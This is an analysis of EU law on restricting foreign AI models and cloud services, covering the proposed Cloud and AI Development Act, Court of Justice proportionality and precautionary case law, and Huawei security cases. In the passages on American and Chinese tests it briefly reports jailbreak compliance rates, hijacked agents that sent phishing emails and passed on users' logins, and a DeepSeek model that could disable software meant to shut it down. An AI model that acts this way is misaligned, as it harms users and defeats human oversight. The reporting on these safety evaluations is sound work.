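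Two other French policies come close to this kind of support. The 2025 strategy paper sets the goal of spreading AI throughout society, which promotes the technology without favouring a company. Lecornu also promised a public-health assistant for Ameli, the state health insurer's online service. The state would buy the assistant for patients to use, so whichever company supplied the model would reach the public with the state's recommendation.

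### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed a regulation, COM(2026) 502, that combines support and restriction. According to the Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), EU providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. Three companies from outside the EU now control over 70% of that market. The Commission wants to double EU providers' share to 30%, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*.

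The Commission aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years. Member states would designate zones where data centres get permits faster, and the Commission could name "frontier AI priority projects", which would get access to publicly funded computing power.

The restrictions concern cloud services that public bodies buy, meaning computing power and software that they use over the internet. The Commission would sort these services into four "Union assurance levels", each adding to the one below:

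| Level | Main conditions | Can a provider under foreign control qualify? | Assumed share of public-sector use cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provider, equipment and customer data in the EU; the provider assesses itself | Yes, if its home country does not make it report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them | 70% |
| 2 | Staff and subcontractors in the EU too; independent audit; no use of the data to train foreign AI | Yes, if it can prevent foreign access to data, foreign disruption of the service and the application of foreign sanctions | 20% |
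| 3 | Staff who are EU citizens | Only if the Commission has recognised its home country | 9% |
| 4 | The highest cybersecurity certificate; effective control over the software | No | 1% |

The European Commission calls these percentages an approximation. For its impact assessment, it derived them from discussions with three public authorities, which represented about 200 of an estimated 6,400 relevant public bodies, and found them roughly in line with French, Polish and Italian experience. The percentages count use cases without weighing them by cost or volume of data.

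Each member state would have a year to identify the public activities that matter for public order, in areas such as energy, health, defence and policing, and to choose level 2, 3 or 4 for each. It would repeat this every two years. The Commission could impose a different level if it found the state's choice inadequate. All other public bodies would have to use level 1 services. A buyer could depart from these rules if no suitable service existed, a similar tender in the previous year had attracted no suitable bids, or the cost was disproportionate. The Commission did not define a disproportionate cost, and in *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, Eubelius expects competitors to challenge buyers who rely on that exception.

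Private companies in critical sectors could carry out similar assessments voluntarily. The Commission could later require them, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), so the effects might spread beyond the public sector.

### Who controls the provider?

At levels 3 and 4, a provider can be excluded because of its ownership, however good its security is. Under the European Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), auditors would trace every shareholder up to the ultimate owner. The provider would have to list anyone with at least 5% of its capital or votes, and anyone entitled to veto a transfer of shares or to buy shares before others.

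Five per cent is a threshold for disclosure and does not by itself amount to control. Auditors would also ask who appoints the directors, whether any shareholder can block strategic decisions, and whether a lender or long-term supplier has similar power over the company. A European start-up with mostly foreign investors could pass if none of them could control it.

American companies face a harder problem because the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities demand data from them wherever they store it. William Fry's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* concludes that an American company cannot in practice reach level 3 alone, and suggests a joint venture such as S3NS, which the French defence company Thales runs in partnership with Google. The Commission's impact assessment puts such ventures at level 2, although a note in the annexes suggests that some could reach level 3.

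To open level 3 to a foreign country's companies, the Commission would have to find that the country protects personal data adequately and cannot force a provider to hand over data unlawfully or to disrupt its service. The country would also have to meet two trade conditions, keeping its market open to EU cloud services and giving them equal access to public contracts.

None of the four levels measures how safe an AI model is. Online access to an AI system counts as a cloud service, but recital 10 excludes the system itself and its underlying model. Apparently, then, a European host could offer a ministry an American or Chinese model at a high assurance level, though the requirement for control over software might make that difficult at level 4. The criteria don't cover computer hardware, so a provider could use foreign chips.

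### Fifteen points out of 120

Another part of the proposal, Article 32, does cover AI systems. It would require public bodies buying "innovative" cloud services or AI systems to award points for "Union added value", whatever the contract's value. Bidders would earn points for using software, hardware or models developed in the EU, for strengthening the EU's supply chain, and for innovation that helps a European cloud and AI industry grow.

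The points would have to be secondary and could not decide the award. Recital 67, which is not binding, suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120, or 12.5%. In a close contest, 15 points could still change the winner, and it is not obvious how a criterion can count toward the score without ever deciding the award.

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026) lists several reasons for these measures, including the protection of public order, less reliance on "non-sovereign" services, and the EU's competitiveness. In the proposal itself, "public order" includes economic security.

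### Where the proposal stands

The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both agree on it. A European Parliamentary Research Service briefing, *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), still treated it as legislation in progress on 18 November 2026. A week earlier, members of the Parliament had pressed for less dependence on foreign cloud providers, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026).

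William Fry thinks adoption is unlikely before 2027. The impact assessment assumes that negotiations will end by the last quarter of 2027 and that the rules will take effect in early 2029.

The European Parliament's researchers found that several EU stakeholders support the proposal, while others, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory. Peters (2026) calls it discriminatory in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, written for the CCIA, an association of technology companies.

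### How courts review EU legislation

If the regulation becomes law, courts will review it more leniently than a national law with the same content. The EU's legislators must also respect proportionality, but where they have to make political, economic and social choices, the Court of Justice asks only whether a measure is "manifestly inappropriate" for its aim. It took this approach in *Fedesa* (1990), when it upheld an EU ban on certain hormones in livestock farming.

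The EU bans the sale of snus, a moist tobacco that users place under the lip, everywhere except Sweden, but allows cigarettes in every member state. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the ban in 2004 and again in 2018. It accepted that legislators could treat snus differently because it was new to most of the EU market and attractive to young people. By contrast, after the German gambling cases, a member state that banned the less harmful product and allowed the more harmful one would need a strong justification.

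The Court's leniency has limits. In 2006 it annulled an EU support scheme for cotton growers because the Council could not show that it had considered their labour costs. The Court also applies stricter review when an EU law seriously interferes with fundamental rights, and on that basis it declared the directive on storing telephone and internet records invalid in 2014. Member states would carry out the risk assessments under the Cloud and AI Development Act, so a court might well review a state's choice of level more strictly than the levels themselves.

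### Restrictions and support side by side

The regulators who acted against ChatGPT and DeepSeek in Italy and Germany are independent of the ministries that fund domestic AI, while the Czech and Dutch governments imposed their limits themselves.

| | Restriction and present status | Reason given for it | Support for domestic or European AI | Reason given for the support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Order against ChatGPT, March 2023 (lifted in April 2023; later fine annulled in 2026); order against DeepSeek, January 2025 (no known change) | Breaches of the GDPR | Up to €1 billion of venture capital | Growth of Italian technology companies |
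| Germany | Notices asking Apple and Google to remove DeepSeek, June 2025 (Google declined) | Unlawful data transfers to China | More than €1.6 billion for AI; half the cost of JUPITER; F13; plan with Mistral and SAP | Digital sovereignty and competitiveness |
| Netherlands | DeepSeek off civil servants' devices, 2025 (no known change) | Risk of espionage | €13.5 million for GPT-NL | Less dependence on foreign models |
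| Czech Republic | DeepSeek banned in the state administration, July 2025 (no known change) | Chinese state's access to data | No known national champion; a Prague university leads the EU-funded OpenEuroLLM | Open models for Europe's languages |
| France | No known ban on a foreign chatbot; replacement of Palantir announced in June 2026 | Dependence on American suppliers | €655 million more for AI; contracts with Mistral; assistant for about a million state staff; president's appeal to download Le Chat | Sovereignty and continued access |
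| European Union | Proposed limits on the cloud services that public bodies may buy (under negotiation) | Public order, including economic security | AI factories; €20 billion gigafactory fund; proposed "Union added value" points | Competitiveness and less reliance on foreign providers |

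## What evidence of danger must a state produce?

The Italian and German authorities that acted against ChatGPT and DeepSeek relied on data protection law, so they did not have to prove that either chatbot had dangerous abilities. A government that limited a foreign model because of its abilities would have to prove that those abilities were dangerous. European judges have explained what such proof involves in cases about a lottery prize, whisky and breakfast cereal.

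### A lottery win in Stockholm

Diana Lindman lived in the Åland Islands, a self-governing region of Finland. In January 1998 she won a million kronor in a Swedish lottery, with a ticket she had bought on a visit to Sweden. Finland taxed the prize as earned income. If she had won a Finnish lottery, she would have owed no tax.

In *Lindman* (2003), a European Court of Justice case, the Finnish government admitted that its tax on foreign lottery winnings was discriminatory and led Finns to prefer Finnish lotteries. It defended the tax as a way to prevent fraud and reduce the social damage of gambling. Norway, which supported Finland, listed divorce and suicide among the harms of addiction.

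These reasons were plausible, but the Court held that a state offering such reasons must also supply an analysis of whether its measure is appropriate and proportionate. The file contained "no statistical or other evidence" of how serious the risks were, let alone of a causal link between those risks and Finns playing lotteries abroad. The Court ruled against Finland without leaving any assessment to the judges in Åland.

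The missing causal link matters most when a government treats foreign companies differently. Proof that lotteries ruin families could justify taxing all lottery prizes, but not taxing only Swedish ones.

### Evidence that arrives late

Some German judges took *Lindman* to mean that a state must study a danger before it legislates. The administrative courts in Gießen and Stuttgart pointed out in *Markus Stoß* that the Länder had commissioned no study of gambling addiction before they agreed their 2004 lottery treaty. The European Court of Justice said the judges had misread *Lindman*. A state must give the court reviewing a measure all the evidence that court needs to be satisfied that the measure is proportionate, but the state does not lose merely because it has no study that predates the law.

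The rule is reasonable, since governments often have to legislate in a hurry. It also lets a government restrict first and look for reasons afterwards.

Scotland's minimum price for alcohol shows how much evidence produced after a law is passed can matter. The Scottish Parliament passed the law in 2012, but a challenge by whisky producers delayed it for years. The Court of Justice told the national judges to consider the evidence available when they ruled. In 2016, after that decision, researchers at the University of Sheffield published a comparison of how a minimum price and higher taxes would affect different kinds of drinkers. The study addressed the Court's suggestion that taxes might work as well, and the UK Supreme Court had it available when it upheld the law. The Supreme Court also gave weight to a clause under which the minimum price would lapse after six years unless Parliament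 renewed it. Judges seem more willing to accept uncertain evidence when the legislature has committed to reviewing the law.

The Court of Justice also held that a government must show that its measure is suitable and necessary, but need not prove that no other imaginable measure would work as well. In practice, a company that thinks a milder rule would be enough should be ready to name one.

### Acting before the science is settled

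In the Danish vitamin case the Court applied the precautionary principle, under which a state may act before the science on a danger is settled, and set out what the risk assessment must cover. The state must identify the harm that the product might cause, then comprehensively assess how likely and how serious that harm would be, using the most reliable data and the latest international research. If the studies are still inconclusive after that, but real harm is likely should the risk materialise, the state may restrict the product.

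So a state can rely on uncertainty only if it has investigated the danger and the uncertainty remains. According to a law firm's client memo, Keller & Heckman's *EC Commission v. Kingdom of Denmark (C-192/01)* (2003), the Danish judgment confirmed a ruling against Norway from two years earlier.

That ruling came from the EFTA Court, which applies single market rules to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Norway had banned cornflakes fortified with iron and three B vitamins, and Kellogg's Nordic company complained, as Agence Europe's *EFTA Court rules that Norway is not meeting its obligations* (2001) reported. In *EFTA Surveillance Authority v The Kingdom of Norway*, the precautionary principle did not justify the ban because Norway, like Denmark, had relied on the lack of a nutritional need. Similarly, a government that thinks nobody needs a companion chatbot still has to show that the chatbot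 harms people.

The rule against relying on purely hypothetical risks is older than the Danish case. *Precautionary Principle*, a case note on two 2002 judgments about antibiotics in animal feed, explains that a ban could not rest on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified".

One common argument about Chinese AI comes close to that limit. The US House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found in a joint report published in November that the behaviour and security of Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". That may well be true, but if a European government relied on this finding, a court would ask for evidence of a difference that tests miss. The government could cite a documented case of hidden behaviour in the model it wanted to restrict. The mere possibility would not be enough, because it applies to domestic models too.

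### How closely did judges look at gambling?

The Court did not always hold governments to this standard. Planzer's *Proportionality Review in EU Gambling Law* compares the Court's assumptions about gambling addiction with the empirical research and finds that the research supports only some of them. He argues that the Court treated gambling as a question of public morality, partly because of the political context of the early cases. As a result, nobody properly assessed the risks.

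Planzer also found that the Court was most lenient about a state's choice of licensing model, such as a monopoly or a limited number of licences, and strictest about penalties and the procedure for awarding licences. He found that the Court applied a different standard in judgments on alcohol and on dangers to internet users, which raise similar concerns about consumers.

Planzer's findings are a reason to be careful about using the gambling cases as a guide to AI. In *Markus Stoß* the Court explained the states' wide discretion partly by moral, religious and cultural factors. A state might claim similar discretion over sexual chatbots, but it is hard to see why moral traditions should affect how dangerous it is for a model to write malicious software. The food cases, which are more demanding, are probably a better guide to that kind of risk. If Planzer is right about penalties, a state that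 fined its citizens for using a foreign chatbot could expect closer review than one that required chatbots to have a licence.

### Dangerous in any hands, or only in foreign ones?

Suppose a government restricts a foreign model on the grounds that it helps people break into computers. If its claim is that any model with that ability is dangerous, whoever makes it, the government needs good measurements of what the model can do and evidence of the harm that would follow. That evidence supports limiting every model with the same ability, including domestic ones.

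The government could also be claiming that the foreign provider's model is more dangerous than the domestic champion's, for instance because it refuses fewer harmful requests. To prove that, the government would need to run the same tests on both models under the same conditions, because measurements of the foreign model alone cannot show which is more dangerous.

A third claim is about the provider, not the model. The Czech government, for example, feared that the Chinese state could obtain DeepSeek's data. Tests of the model's abilities don't address this claim, and the argument usually becomes one about national security. *Elisa Eesti*, a case about Huawei equipment in Estonian mobile networks, concerns how specific the state's national security assessment must be.

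### What the American tests found

The most extensive public comparisons come from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which NIST published on 30 September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI built others with universities and federal agencies.

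Two of the results directly concern safety. When testers used a common technique for getting around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agents, AI programs that carry out tasks for a user. Agents running on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than those running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the task. In the simulation, some of the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails and passed on users' login details.

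In CAISI's evaluation, the best American model solved over 20% more of the cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The evaluation therefore gave a government grounds to worry about American models' abilities as well as DeepSeek's safeguards. CAISI also compared price, performance and popularity, which a court would have to leave aside because being worse value does not make a product dangerous.

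CAISI has since tested several more Chinese models. In November 2025 it found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release. In April 2026 CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives more detail on its methods. The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June as an open-weight model, meaning that anybody can download and run its trained parameters. On a public test of how far a model can get in exploiting known flaws in the engine behind the Chrome browser, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 40.7%, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57.2%. To measure ability, CAISI switched off the additional safeguards that the American companies include in their public versions.

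The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved the same kind of work without the malicious framing. It answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models. CAISI scored whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answer was correct. A court would want to know whether the answers were correct, since a detailed wrong answer may not help anyone.

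GLM-5.2 did much better on hijacking, only nine months after the test in which DeepSeek's agents had done so badly. None of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried on its agents succeeded, although it held out for less time than the closed American models against attacks developed specially for each model. If a government had restricted "Chinese models" as a group because of the 2025 figures, its evidence would not have been true of the leading Chinese open-weight model by the following summer. The Court often takes more than a year to answer a national judge's questions, and by then the company may have replaced the model at issue two or three times.

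### Testing the same thing

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, tested it on its own servers, and warned that Z.ai's online service might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. For the safeguard tests, it used the American models as the public gets them, with their companies' extra filters switched on. This is a fair way to compare what a user can get from a downloaded Chinese model and from an American service. It is much weaker evidence about a Chinese company's own app, which may also have added filters, so a government that wanted to block the app would need tests of the app.

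Anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on what a determined user could get out of the model. But that danger comes from publishing the weights, so it would exist whichever country the model came from. Mistral also publishes the weights of many of its models.

CAISI mostly compares Chinese models with American ones, which leaves a gap in the evidence available to European governments. If France limited DeepSeek because its safeguards were weak, the relevant comparison would be with Mistral, and an 8% score for some American models would not provide that comparison.

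### When the tester has an interest in the result

The US government is not a neutral judge of Chinese AI, because it also promotes American AI. When CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted" and that American AI "dominates". NIST says CAISI is a key part of the effort to advance American leadership in AI. The House Committee on Homeland Security put its findings about the risks of Chinese models in the same report as recommendations headed "Build the American Alternative".

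A European court could admit such evidence. Judges in the EU are generally free to weigh evidence by its reliability, and a tester's interest is one of several possible reasons for doubt. A safety test designed by a domestic champion would deserve the same suspicion as the Austrian survey of rival dentists in *Hartlauer*. CAISI's tests would be more credible because it is a government laboratory and publishes much of its method, but a judge would still look for confirmation from another source.

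A fair amount of evidence supports CAISI's findings. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found in its own tests that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, and CAISI had also placed GLM-5.2's cyber abilities at about that level. CAISI and AISI then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together, and CAISI reported a score of 32% on the Chrome test, well above GLM-5.2's. CAISI's credibility is also helped by its finding that GLM-5.2 resisted the known hijacking attacks, because a tester that wanted only to discredit Chinese models would have had little reason to publish it.

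Some of the most persuasive evidence comes from Chinese sources with no obvious reason to help American competitors. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai warned on 14 August 2026 that its next model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its controls. Companies have commercial reasons to boast about their products, but a warning that delays the product is harder to dismiss as marketing. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that a Chinese safety group tested DeepSeek's latest model in October and found stronger controls than in earlier versions, but the model could still disable software meant to shut it down and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks.

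Secret tests are a bigger problem than a tester with a stake in the result. CAISI has good reasons to keep its benchmarks for hijacking and for dangerous questions private, since developers could train their models on published questions and some of the questions are sensitive. But a company cannot challenge a score if it has not seen the test. Under *Markus Stoß*, the state must supply evidence that satisfies the court, and a score on undisclosed questions is weak evidence unless the judge can at least examine them in confidence.

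### When there are no test results

The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match published safety results to only 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Nine of those models had results at or before launch. The companies may have run tests without publishing the results.

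Under *Lindman*, this silence would be a weak reason for a ban, because the state has the burden of proving danger. The figure also covers only Chinese companies, so it cannot show that they disclose less than European ones do. The figure would be better used to justify asking both domestic and foreign companies for the results, so far as the AI Act leaves a national authority any power to do so. If a company then refused, a judge could reasonably hold that against it.

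### When experts disagree

Tests can measure what a model does, but experts disagree widely about whether that would lead to a catastrophe. More than a hundred of them wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by Yoshua Bengio. They broadly agree that criminals already use AI for fraud and cyberattacks. According to the report, several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. It is unclear how far practical obstacles, such as the need for materials and laboratory skill, would still stop novices. Experts disagree most about how likely humans are to lose control of advanced AI systems.

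A court can uphold a restriction without settling the scientific dispute. In one of the 2002 antibiotics cases, the EU had banned a growth promoter although its own scientific committee saw no immediate risk to people. The judges held that an authority that departs from its advisers must explain why, with reasons of at least the same scientific quality, and they upheld the ban because the EU had done so. A government could therefore side with the experts who worry about loss of control, provided it had considered the opposing arguments and could answer them in detail. Its case would be weaker if it quoted one alarming estimate and ignored the rest.

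The government would also have to keep its evidence current. The report came out in February 2026. In April, according to AISI, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen since it began testing. A judge ruling on the evidence available at the end of the year would have much more reason to take cyber risk seriously than one ruling in January.

Both of those models are American, and the experts disagree about powerful AI in general. A government could use their fears to defend a limit on any model above a certain level of ability. If the limit applied only to companies from one country, the government would still need evidence about those companies.

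## What changes when a state pleads national security?

A government that limits companies from only one country will often give national security as its reason. The Court of Justice does not accept that this takes the measure out of EU law, though it gives states more room when the threat is serious. Governments have repeatedly argued otherwise, relying on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union (TEU), the EU's other founding treaty, which provides that national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State".

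### Inside EU law or outside it

The Court drew the line most clearly in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), on French and Belgian laws that made telephone and internet companies store records of their customers' communications. If an intelligence service collects the data itself, national law governs and the EU's rules on private communications do not apply. If the state orders private companies to collect it, EU law applies, because EU rules govern those companies whatever the state's purpose. But EU law allows a state to order companies to keep everybody's traffic records for a limited time, under independent review, to meet a serious and genuine threat to national security, but not to fight crime.

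In *Protectus* (2024), a Slovak company lost its security clearances for both Slovak and EU secrets because of classified information. The Court held that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights applied only to the loss of the EU clearance. MediaLaws' *5G Infrastructure, National Security and EU Constitutionalism* quotes the judgment's general rule that a national security purpose "cannot render EU law inapplicable".

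A government that pleads security can mean one of two things. It may be relying on the "public security" exception in Articles 36 and 52 TFEU, which is part of EU law. It then admits to restricting trade and has to justify the restriction, including its proportionality. Or it may be claiming that the matter falls outside EU law. If it does, those questions do not arise, and only national courts and constitutions control the matter. An intelligence agency's choice of AI model for its own analysts probably falls outside EU law. A rule that stops citizens or companies from buying a foreign chatbot falls within it, because the rule interferes with a service, and the AI Act's exclusion of national security does not change that.

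### Huawei in Estonia

*Elisa Eesti* (C-354/24) is the first case to apply these principles to a ban aimed at a 5G equipment supplier. The Court is not known to have given judgment by early December 2026, so the best guide is the opinion Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta delivered on 19 March. The judges often follow such opinions but are not bound by them.

Elisa Eesti, owned by the Finnish company Elisa, runs one of Estonia's three nationwide mobile networks. Ericsson and Nokia supplied its core network, which manages traffic for the whole system, according to Just Security's *Cybersecurity Meets Geopolitics at Top EU Court*. Huawei supplied the radio network, the base stations that phones connect to. Estonian law requires operators to get authorisation for their network hardware and software, which must not endanger national security. In 2022 Elisa Eesti asked the TTJA, Estonia's consumer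 protection and technical regulator, to authorise its Huawei equipment.

Estonia judges suppliers on 12 criteria, and several of them concern the supplier's home country more than the supplier. They ask whether that country:

- fails to respect democracy and human rights
- behaves aggressively in cyberspace
- has carried out cyberattacks on EU member states
- subjects the company to state authority without independent judicial control

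According to Just Security, the answer in Huawei's case is yes on all four counts. The regulator consulted the government's Cybersecurity Council, which treated Huawei as high-risk. The regulator then allowed Elisa to use the 5G equipment only until the end of 2025 and the 2G to 4G equipment only until the end of 2029. The authorities relied mainly on who had made the components and much less on what each component did.

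Elisa sued in December 2022, arguing that the authorities had not shown that a risk existed, how likely it was or what damage it could cause. The Court had demanded something close to this from Denmark in its vitamins case. The Tallinn Administrative Court sent six questions to Luxembourg on 15 May 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert, and seven other governments submitted observations. MLex's *Denmark flags EU law fears over Estonian Huawei security dispute* (2026) reported that Denmark's emergency preparedness ministry had raised concerns that the case could affect Danish telecom rules and risk assessments. The deadline for Elisa's 5G equipment passed nearly three months before Ćapeta gave her opinion.

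### Ćapeta's opinion

Ćapeta first asked whether EU law applied. The European Electronic Communications Code, a 2018 directive, requires states to make operators manage risks to the security of their networks, and she read it as covering both hardware and software. Estonia was therefore acting in a field that the EU regulates, and Article 4(2) TEU did not exempt it from EU law.

She then classified the authorisation scheme as a restriction on the freedom to provide networks, which Article 12(1) of the Code protects. A state can justify such a restriction on the few grounds listed in Article 52 TFEU, which include public security. Estonia should have notified the Commission of the scheme, but its failure did not make the rules unenforceable, because the Code does not make national rules depend on the Commission's prior approval. Under the directive on draft rules for online services, the same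 failure would have made them unenforceable.

In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-354/24* (2026), Ćapeta sided with Estonia in principle on the main question. She concluded that a member state may exclude equipment because its manufacturer poses a risk to national security, and that its risk assessment may differ between third-country and EU makers of the same equipment. This departs from the reasoning in the gambling and customs cases, where the Court compared the same product on either side of a border and asked why the state feared only one of them. Ćapeta accepts that identical products may carry different risks because different governments stand behind their makers.

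But the authorities must assess the specific equipment, how the operator intends to use it and the risks of that use; a general suspicion is not enough. COBALT, an Estonian law firm that advises clients on such security rules, reads her as requiring a "genuine, present, and sufficiently serious threat" in each case, which is nearly the wording the Court applies to the short list generally.

In Ćapeta's view, judges cannot assess the risk themselves, because that takes deep technical, political and security knowledge. They can still require the authorities to reasonably explain why the risk is genuine, and they have ways of examining sensitive material. Estonia had also relied on a coordinated EU assessment of 5G risks and on the EU's "5G Toolbox" of recommended measures. Neither is binding, but Ćapeta considered them relevant because they identified suppliers such as Huawei as materially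 riskier.

Her two main points are in slight tension. If the danger is a manufacturer's ties to a hostile government, it applies to all the equipment the manufacturer sells, and examining how a particular piece is used can only show how much harm that piece could do. Excluding Huawei from a core network would be easier to defend than excluding it from base stations, and all of Elisa's Huawei equipment was in the radio network. The hardest question in the case is how a judge should treat a decision that depended so heavily on who made the equipment, and Ćapeta leaves that to the court in Tallinn.

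Finally, she concluded that a ban on using equipment before it wears out limits the use of property but does not amount to taking it away, so the operator has no automatic right to compensation. According to MediaLaws, the national court should ask whether the operator had enough time to adapt, counting from when the government first proposed the law, and which market risks a prudent operator could have foreseen. The state would have to pay only if the burden was disproportionately heavy, which is possible even if the ban was necessary.

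### Secret evidence

A duty to explain a decision gives a company little protection if the explanation is classified. Advocate General Andrea Biondi addressed this problem on 8 September 2026 in two Lithuanian cases that the Court of Justice of the European Union has not yet decided. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Lithuania adopted a law that lets public buyers exclude companies for reasons of national security, according to the Court's *Opinion of the Advocate General at the Court* (2026). Autovici lost its place in a tender for passenger cars because the authorities had information about its foreign connections. Skinest Baltija lost its place in a tender for railway equipment.

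Biondi accepted excluding companies from tenders on national security grounds, subject to conditions reported in the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ's *Компании могут исключаться из тендеров по соображениям нацбезопасности* (2026). The authorities must assess the individual company and the particular tender using reasonably current information, and decide case by case how long the exclusion lasts. The company need not see secret material but must at least learn the substance of the decision, while the court reviewing the decision must see all the material.

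The Court has already applied a similar rule to individuals. In *ZZ* (2013), it held that a person whom a state refuses to admit on security grounds must always be told the essence of the reasons. Matevžič (2026), in *Bukla (C-26/25)*, describes what happens without that rule in Hungary, where neither the foreigner nor the immigration authority learns why the security services consider somebody a threat. The services' opinion binds the authority, so nobody there can weigh whether an expulsion is proportionate. Judges can read the file, but the person concerned cannot rebut what is in it. Matevžič's point about rebuttal is hard to answer, though she is not neutral, since she works for the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, which has campaigned and litigated on this issue for seven years.

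An AI company would probably fare no worse than Autovici. A ministry would have a weak case if it barred the company's chatbot "on the advice of the intelligence services" and told the company nothing more.

### Who pays for the removal?

A Danish court has treated an operator more favourably than Ćapeta did. TDC NET, Denmark's largest digital infrastructure company, had used Huawei equipment since 2011 to expand the capacity of its optical fibres, and signed a new agreement with Huawei in 2020. A 2021 law empowered the authorities to prohibit such agreements, and in 2023 the Centre for Cybersecurity ordered the company to remove the equipment.

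On 24 June 2026 the Eastern High Court in Copenhagen awarded TDC NET 80 million kroner, about 12 million US dollars (Xu, *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m*, 2026). The company had asked for 195 million, but the judges thought its calculation too uncertain. They upheld the order to remove Huawei equipment as lawful (B.T., *Staten skal betale 80 millioner til TDC for at fjerne Huawei-udstyr*, 2026). The state had argued that TDC chose to extend its contract when it was already clear that Huawei had spied on it. The judges gave more weight to the fact that TDC had built up the network in good faith since 2011 and now had to replace all of it. Huawei denies American accusations that it spies for China.

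The two results differ largely because the laws differ. The Danish judges applied their own constitution, which entitles an expropriated owner to full compensation. The Danish act, published on the official database Retsinformation, also requires full compensation if a ban amounts to expropriation, and allows a ban only where milder measures would not effectively protect the state's security. Ćapeta was interpreting the Charter, under which compensation is the exception.

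Ćapeta and Biondi both require a specific assessment, but a Danish authority that follows their advice carefully may make compensation more likely. The Danish court counted it in TDC NET's favour that the authorities had aimed the order specifically at the company. The state has appealed on the expropriation question, according to B.T.'s *Staten fortsætter opgør mod TDC i Højesteret* (2026), and the Supreme Court will make the final decision.

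### The plan to revise the Cybersecurity Act

Member states have handled Huawei very differently. Sweden and Latvia moved early to keep it out of core 5G networks, while Germany gave operators until the end of 2026. Just Security cites counts showing that only ten or eleven states had adopted concrete legal measures.

The Commission wants to replace this patchwork with a revised Cybersecurity Act, which it proposed on 20 January 2026 and which is not yet law. The EU could identify countries that raise cybersecurity concerns and list high-risk suppliers from them. Mobile operators would have 36 months to remove those suppliers' key components. The proposal also covers critical sectors other than telecoms, so it might eventually affect companies that supply AI to them.

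Operators object to the cost. GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile industry's association, put it at up to 46 billion US dollars, roughly three times the Commission's figure (Huang 2026, *EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear*). Digi.no's *Huawei for dyrt å erstatte i Europa* reports that Iain Morris, an editor at the trade publication Light Reading, considers the association a poor source because Huawei provides much of its funding, though he does not conclude that the estimate is wrong. Huawei says it had no part in the report. Telecoms executives were still resisting the plan in September (Euronews 2026, *European telecoms execs push back against planned Huawei crackdown*).

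If the EU lists suppliers itself, a government that removes their equipment will be carrying out EU law and will have much less to justify. According to Just Security, lists of suppliers will survive in court only if the authorities explain why particular products are dangerous in particular parts of a network. An EU list may survive with less explanation, since the Court is more lenient towards the EU's own legislators than towards member states.

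### Is an AI model like a base station?

The fears about Huawei equipment are that the Chinese state could use it to eavesdrop or disrupt the network. These fears apply more strongly to some AI products than to base stations, and hardly at all to others. How strongly they apply depends more on where the model runs than on the company's nationality.

| Risk | Foreign network equipment | Chatbot that a foreign company runs | Open-weight model on the user's own servers |
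|---|---|---|---|
| Control by a foreign state | The state could put pressure on the maker | The state could put pressure on a company that runs the service every day | The state could have influenced training, but has no hold on the copy afterwards |
| Remote updates | The maker writes them and the operator installs them | The provider can change the model at any time | None, unless the user downloads a new version |
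| Access to data | Possible through a hidden flaw or maintenance access | The provider receives whatever users type | None, if the user isolates the server |
| Withdrawal of service | Equipment keeps working but loses support and spare parts | The service can stop at once | The provider cannot recall downloaded copies |

A chatbot that runs on servers abroad is in most respects a worse security risk than a base station. Users send their conversations to the company, so nobody needs to find a hidden flaw to read them. Withdrawal of the service is also a real danger, as Anthropic's shutdown of two models in June showed. Anthropic is American, so a government that took this danger seriously would have to worry about its allies too.

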